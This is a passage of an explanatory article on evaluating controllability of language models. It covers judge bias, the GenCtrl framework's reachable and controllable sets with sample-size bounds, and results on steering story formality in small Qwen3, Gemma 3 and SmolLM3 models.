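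Using a judge from another developer reduces the risk, and taking the median of several judges keeps one outlying judge from determining the score. The *DIAL* paper on steering used the median of three judges for its concept scores, although one of them, Phi-4, was also among the models it steered. Neither remedy helps with a bias that all the judges learned from similar training text. Reference texts that people have already rated tie the scale to human judgment, and serve a purpose similar to that of the rated library Zhou and colleagues built. People should also check a sample of the verdicts. They would need roughly 250 comparisons to estimate an agreement rate of about 80% to within 5 percentage points, far more than the 18 rankings reviewed in the study by Labroo and colleagues.

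### What a model can reach

All of these tests compare the output with the request. *GenCtrl* (January 2026), by Cheng and colleagues, most of them at Apple, starts with the more basic question of which levels a model can produce at all. It treats a conversation as a control system that begins in some *initial state*, such as an opening message. The user then supplies inputs, such as a request and later corrections, and a readout measures each reply.

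The *reachable set* for an initial state contains every readout that some input can produce within a given number of turns. The *controllable set* contains the readouts that are reachable from every initial state. Because that requirement is very strict, the researchers also define an *α-controllable set*, which contains the readouts reachable from at least a fraction 1 − α of initial states. In their example, a conversation opens with nothing, "Hi", "Hello" or "Hey", and the user asks for a sentence of length 1 to 10. If lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 are each reachable from exactly three of the four openings, and α is 0.25, those four lengths form the α-controllable set.

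Nobody can try every input, so the sets have to be estimated from samples. For a continuous readout such as formality, the researchers divide the range into N bins and ignore any bin that the model hits with a probability below *p*. They then give a minimum number of samples, *m*, for each initial state:

m ≥ log(δ_R / N) / log(1 − p), and m must be at least N

If the model hits a bin with probability *p* or more, the chance that *m* samples all miss it is at most (1 − p)^m. With N bins, the chance of missing at least one is at most N × (1 − p)^m. The formula keeps this below δ_R, the failure rate for reachability.

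A second formula gives *k*, the number of initial states to sample:

k ≥ log(ε × δ_C) / log(1 − α)

The algorithm keeps only bins that it reached from all *k* initial states. A bin that too few initial states can reach has a probability of less than (1 − α)^k of being kept by mistake. By Markov's inequality, the chance that wrongly kept bins exceed a tolerance ε is at most (1 − α)^k / ε. The formula keeps that chance below δ_C, the failure rate for controllability. The overall confidence is at least (1 − δ_C) × (1 − δ_R)^k.

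Suppose formality runs from 0 to 1 in 10 bins, with p = 0.05, δ_R = 0.001, α = 0.1, and both ε and δ_C at 0.05:

- m ≥ log(0.0001) / log(0.95) = 179.6, so 180 samples for each starting prompt
- k ≥ log(0.0025) / log(0.9) = 56.9, so 57 starting prompts
- total = 180 × 57 = 10,260 generations
- confidence ≥ 0.95 × 0.999^57, or about 90%

If each sample is a conversation of several turns, the number of generations is higher. Finer levels also increase the total. With 100 bins, even a perfect model given evenly spread requests would hit each bin only 1% of the time, so *p* could be no higher than 0.01 and the total would rise to 65,322.

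These bounds assume nothing about how the model works, and they are conservative. In a check with Gemma 3 4B, the first formula gave a sample size of 104, but about 40 samples were enough to reach the guaranteed reliability. The guarantee covers only the chosen readout, requests and starting prompts, so a guarantee for stories does not extend to emails.

### Results on formality

Cheng and colleagues asked three small models for stories with a formality between 0 and 100%. If a story missed the target, they told the model the requested and measured formality and asked it to try again, for up to five turns in total. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models could reach the whole range, and all tended to write formal text. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B could reach the whole range, but SmolLM3-3B couldn't. Qwen3-4B came closest to the requests, with a median error of 0.09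 after five turns.

The examples may have made this easier than it looks. They had formalities of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, and in the three conversations the researchers examined, Qwen3-4B tended to take the closest example and change a few words. When asked for 25.65%, it changed the 25% example, "Wow I'm so tired", to "wow i'm so tired of this weather", which scored 12.27%. After feedback, it wrote "i'm really fed up with the rain today", which scored 25.24%. Adapting the closest example is similar to the lookup strategy of the imaginary model with five memorized styles, except that here the prompt supplied the styles. A request for 62%, about halfway between two examples, would be a better test.

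Feedback helped less than one might expect. Even when the models knew both their target and their last result, they often overshot, especially Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B when they had examples. Qwen3-4B could also get stuck. When asked for 96.31%, it wrote versions of "Kindly proceed to the designated location" that all scored above 99.6%, even after repeated feedback that they were too formal. Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B covered the range better with five examples and a single turn than with five turns of feedback and no examples, while SmolLM3-3B covered it better with the feedback.

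Larger Qwen3 models could reach more of the range, but Qwen3-14B still had a mean error of about 0.25 without examples. Cheng and colleagues compare this with random output, which would give an error of 0.33. A tougher baseline is a model that ignores the number and always writes at a formality of 0.5, which would have a mean error of exactly 0.25. The error alone can't rule out that Qwen3-14B was doing this, but it probably wasn't, because the correlation between request and output had risen with model size up to about 8 billion parameters.

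The same models gave very different results on other tasks. Gemma 3 4B could produce 80% of the requested lengths when asked for strings of 1 to 10 characters, but it could not reliably produce both odd and even numbers on request. When asked for sentences with a given average word length, Qwen3-4B covered only 7% of the range and tended to fall back on stock examples such as the quick brown fox sentence.

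A model can produce every level of formality without matching the level requested. If it picked a level at random each time, it would eventually produce them all, and its controllable set would be complete. Something similar happened when the researchers asked image generators for pictures with a given color saturation. Two of them, FLUX-s and SDXL, covered the full range, but the correlation between requested and measured saturation was below 0.1. Conversely, a model can follow most requests closely but be unable to produce the top of the scale. Developers can use coverage to check whether a level is available, but they need the response curve to check whether requesting that level produces it.
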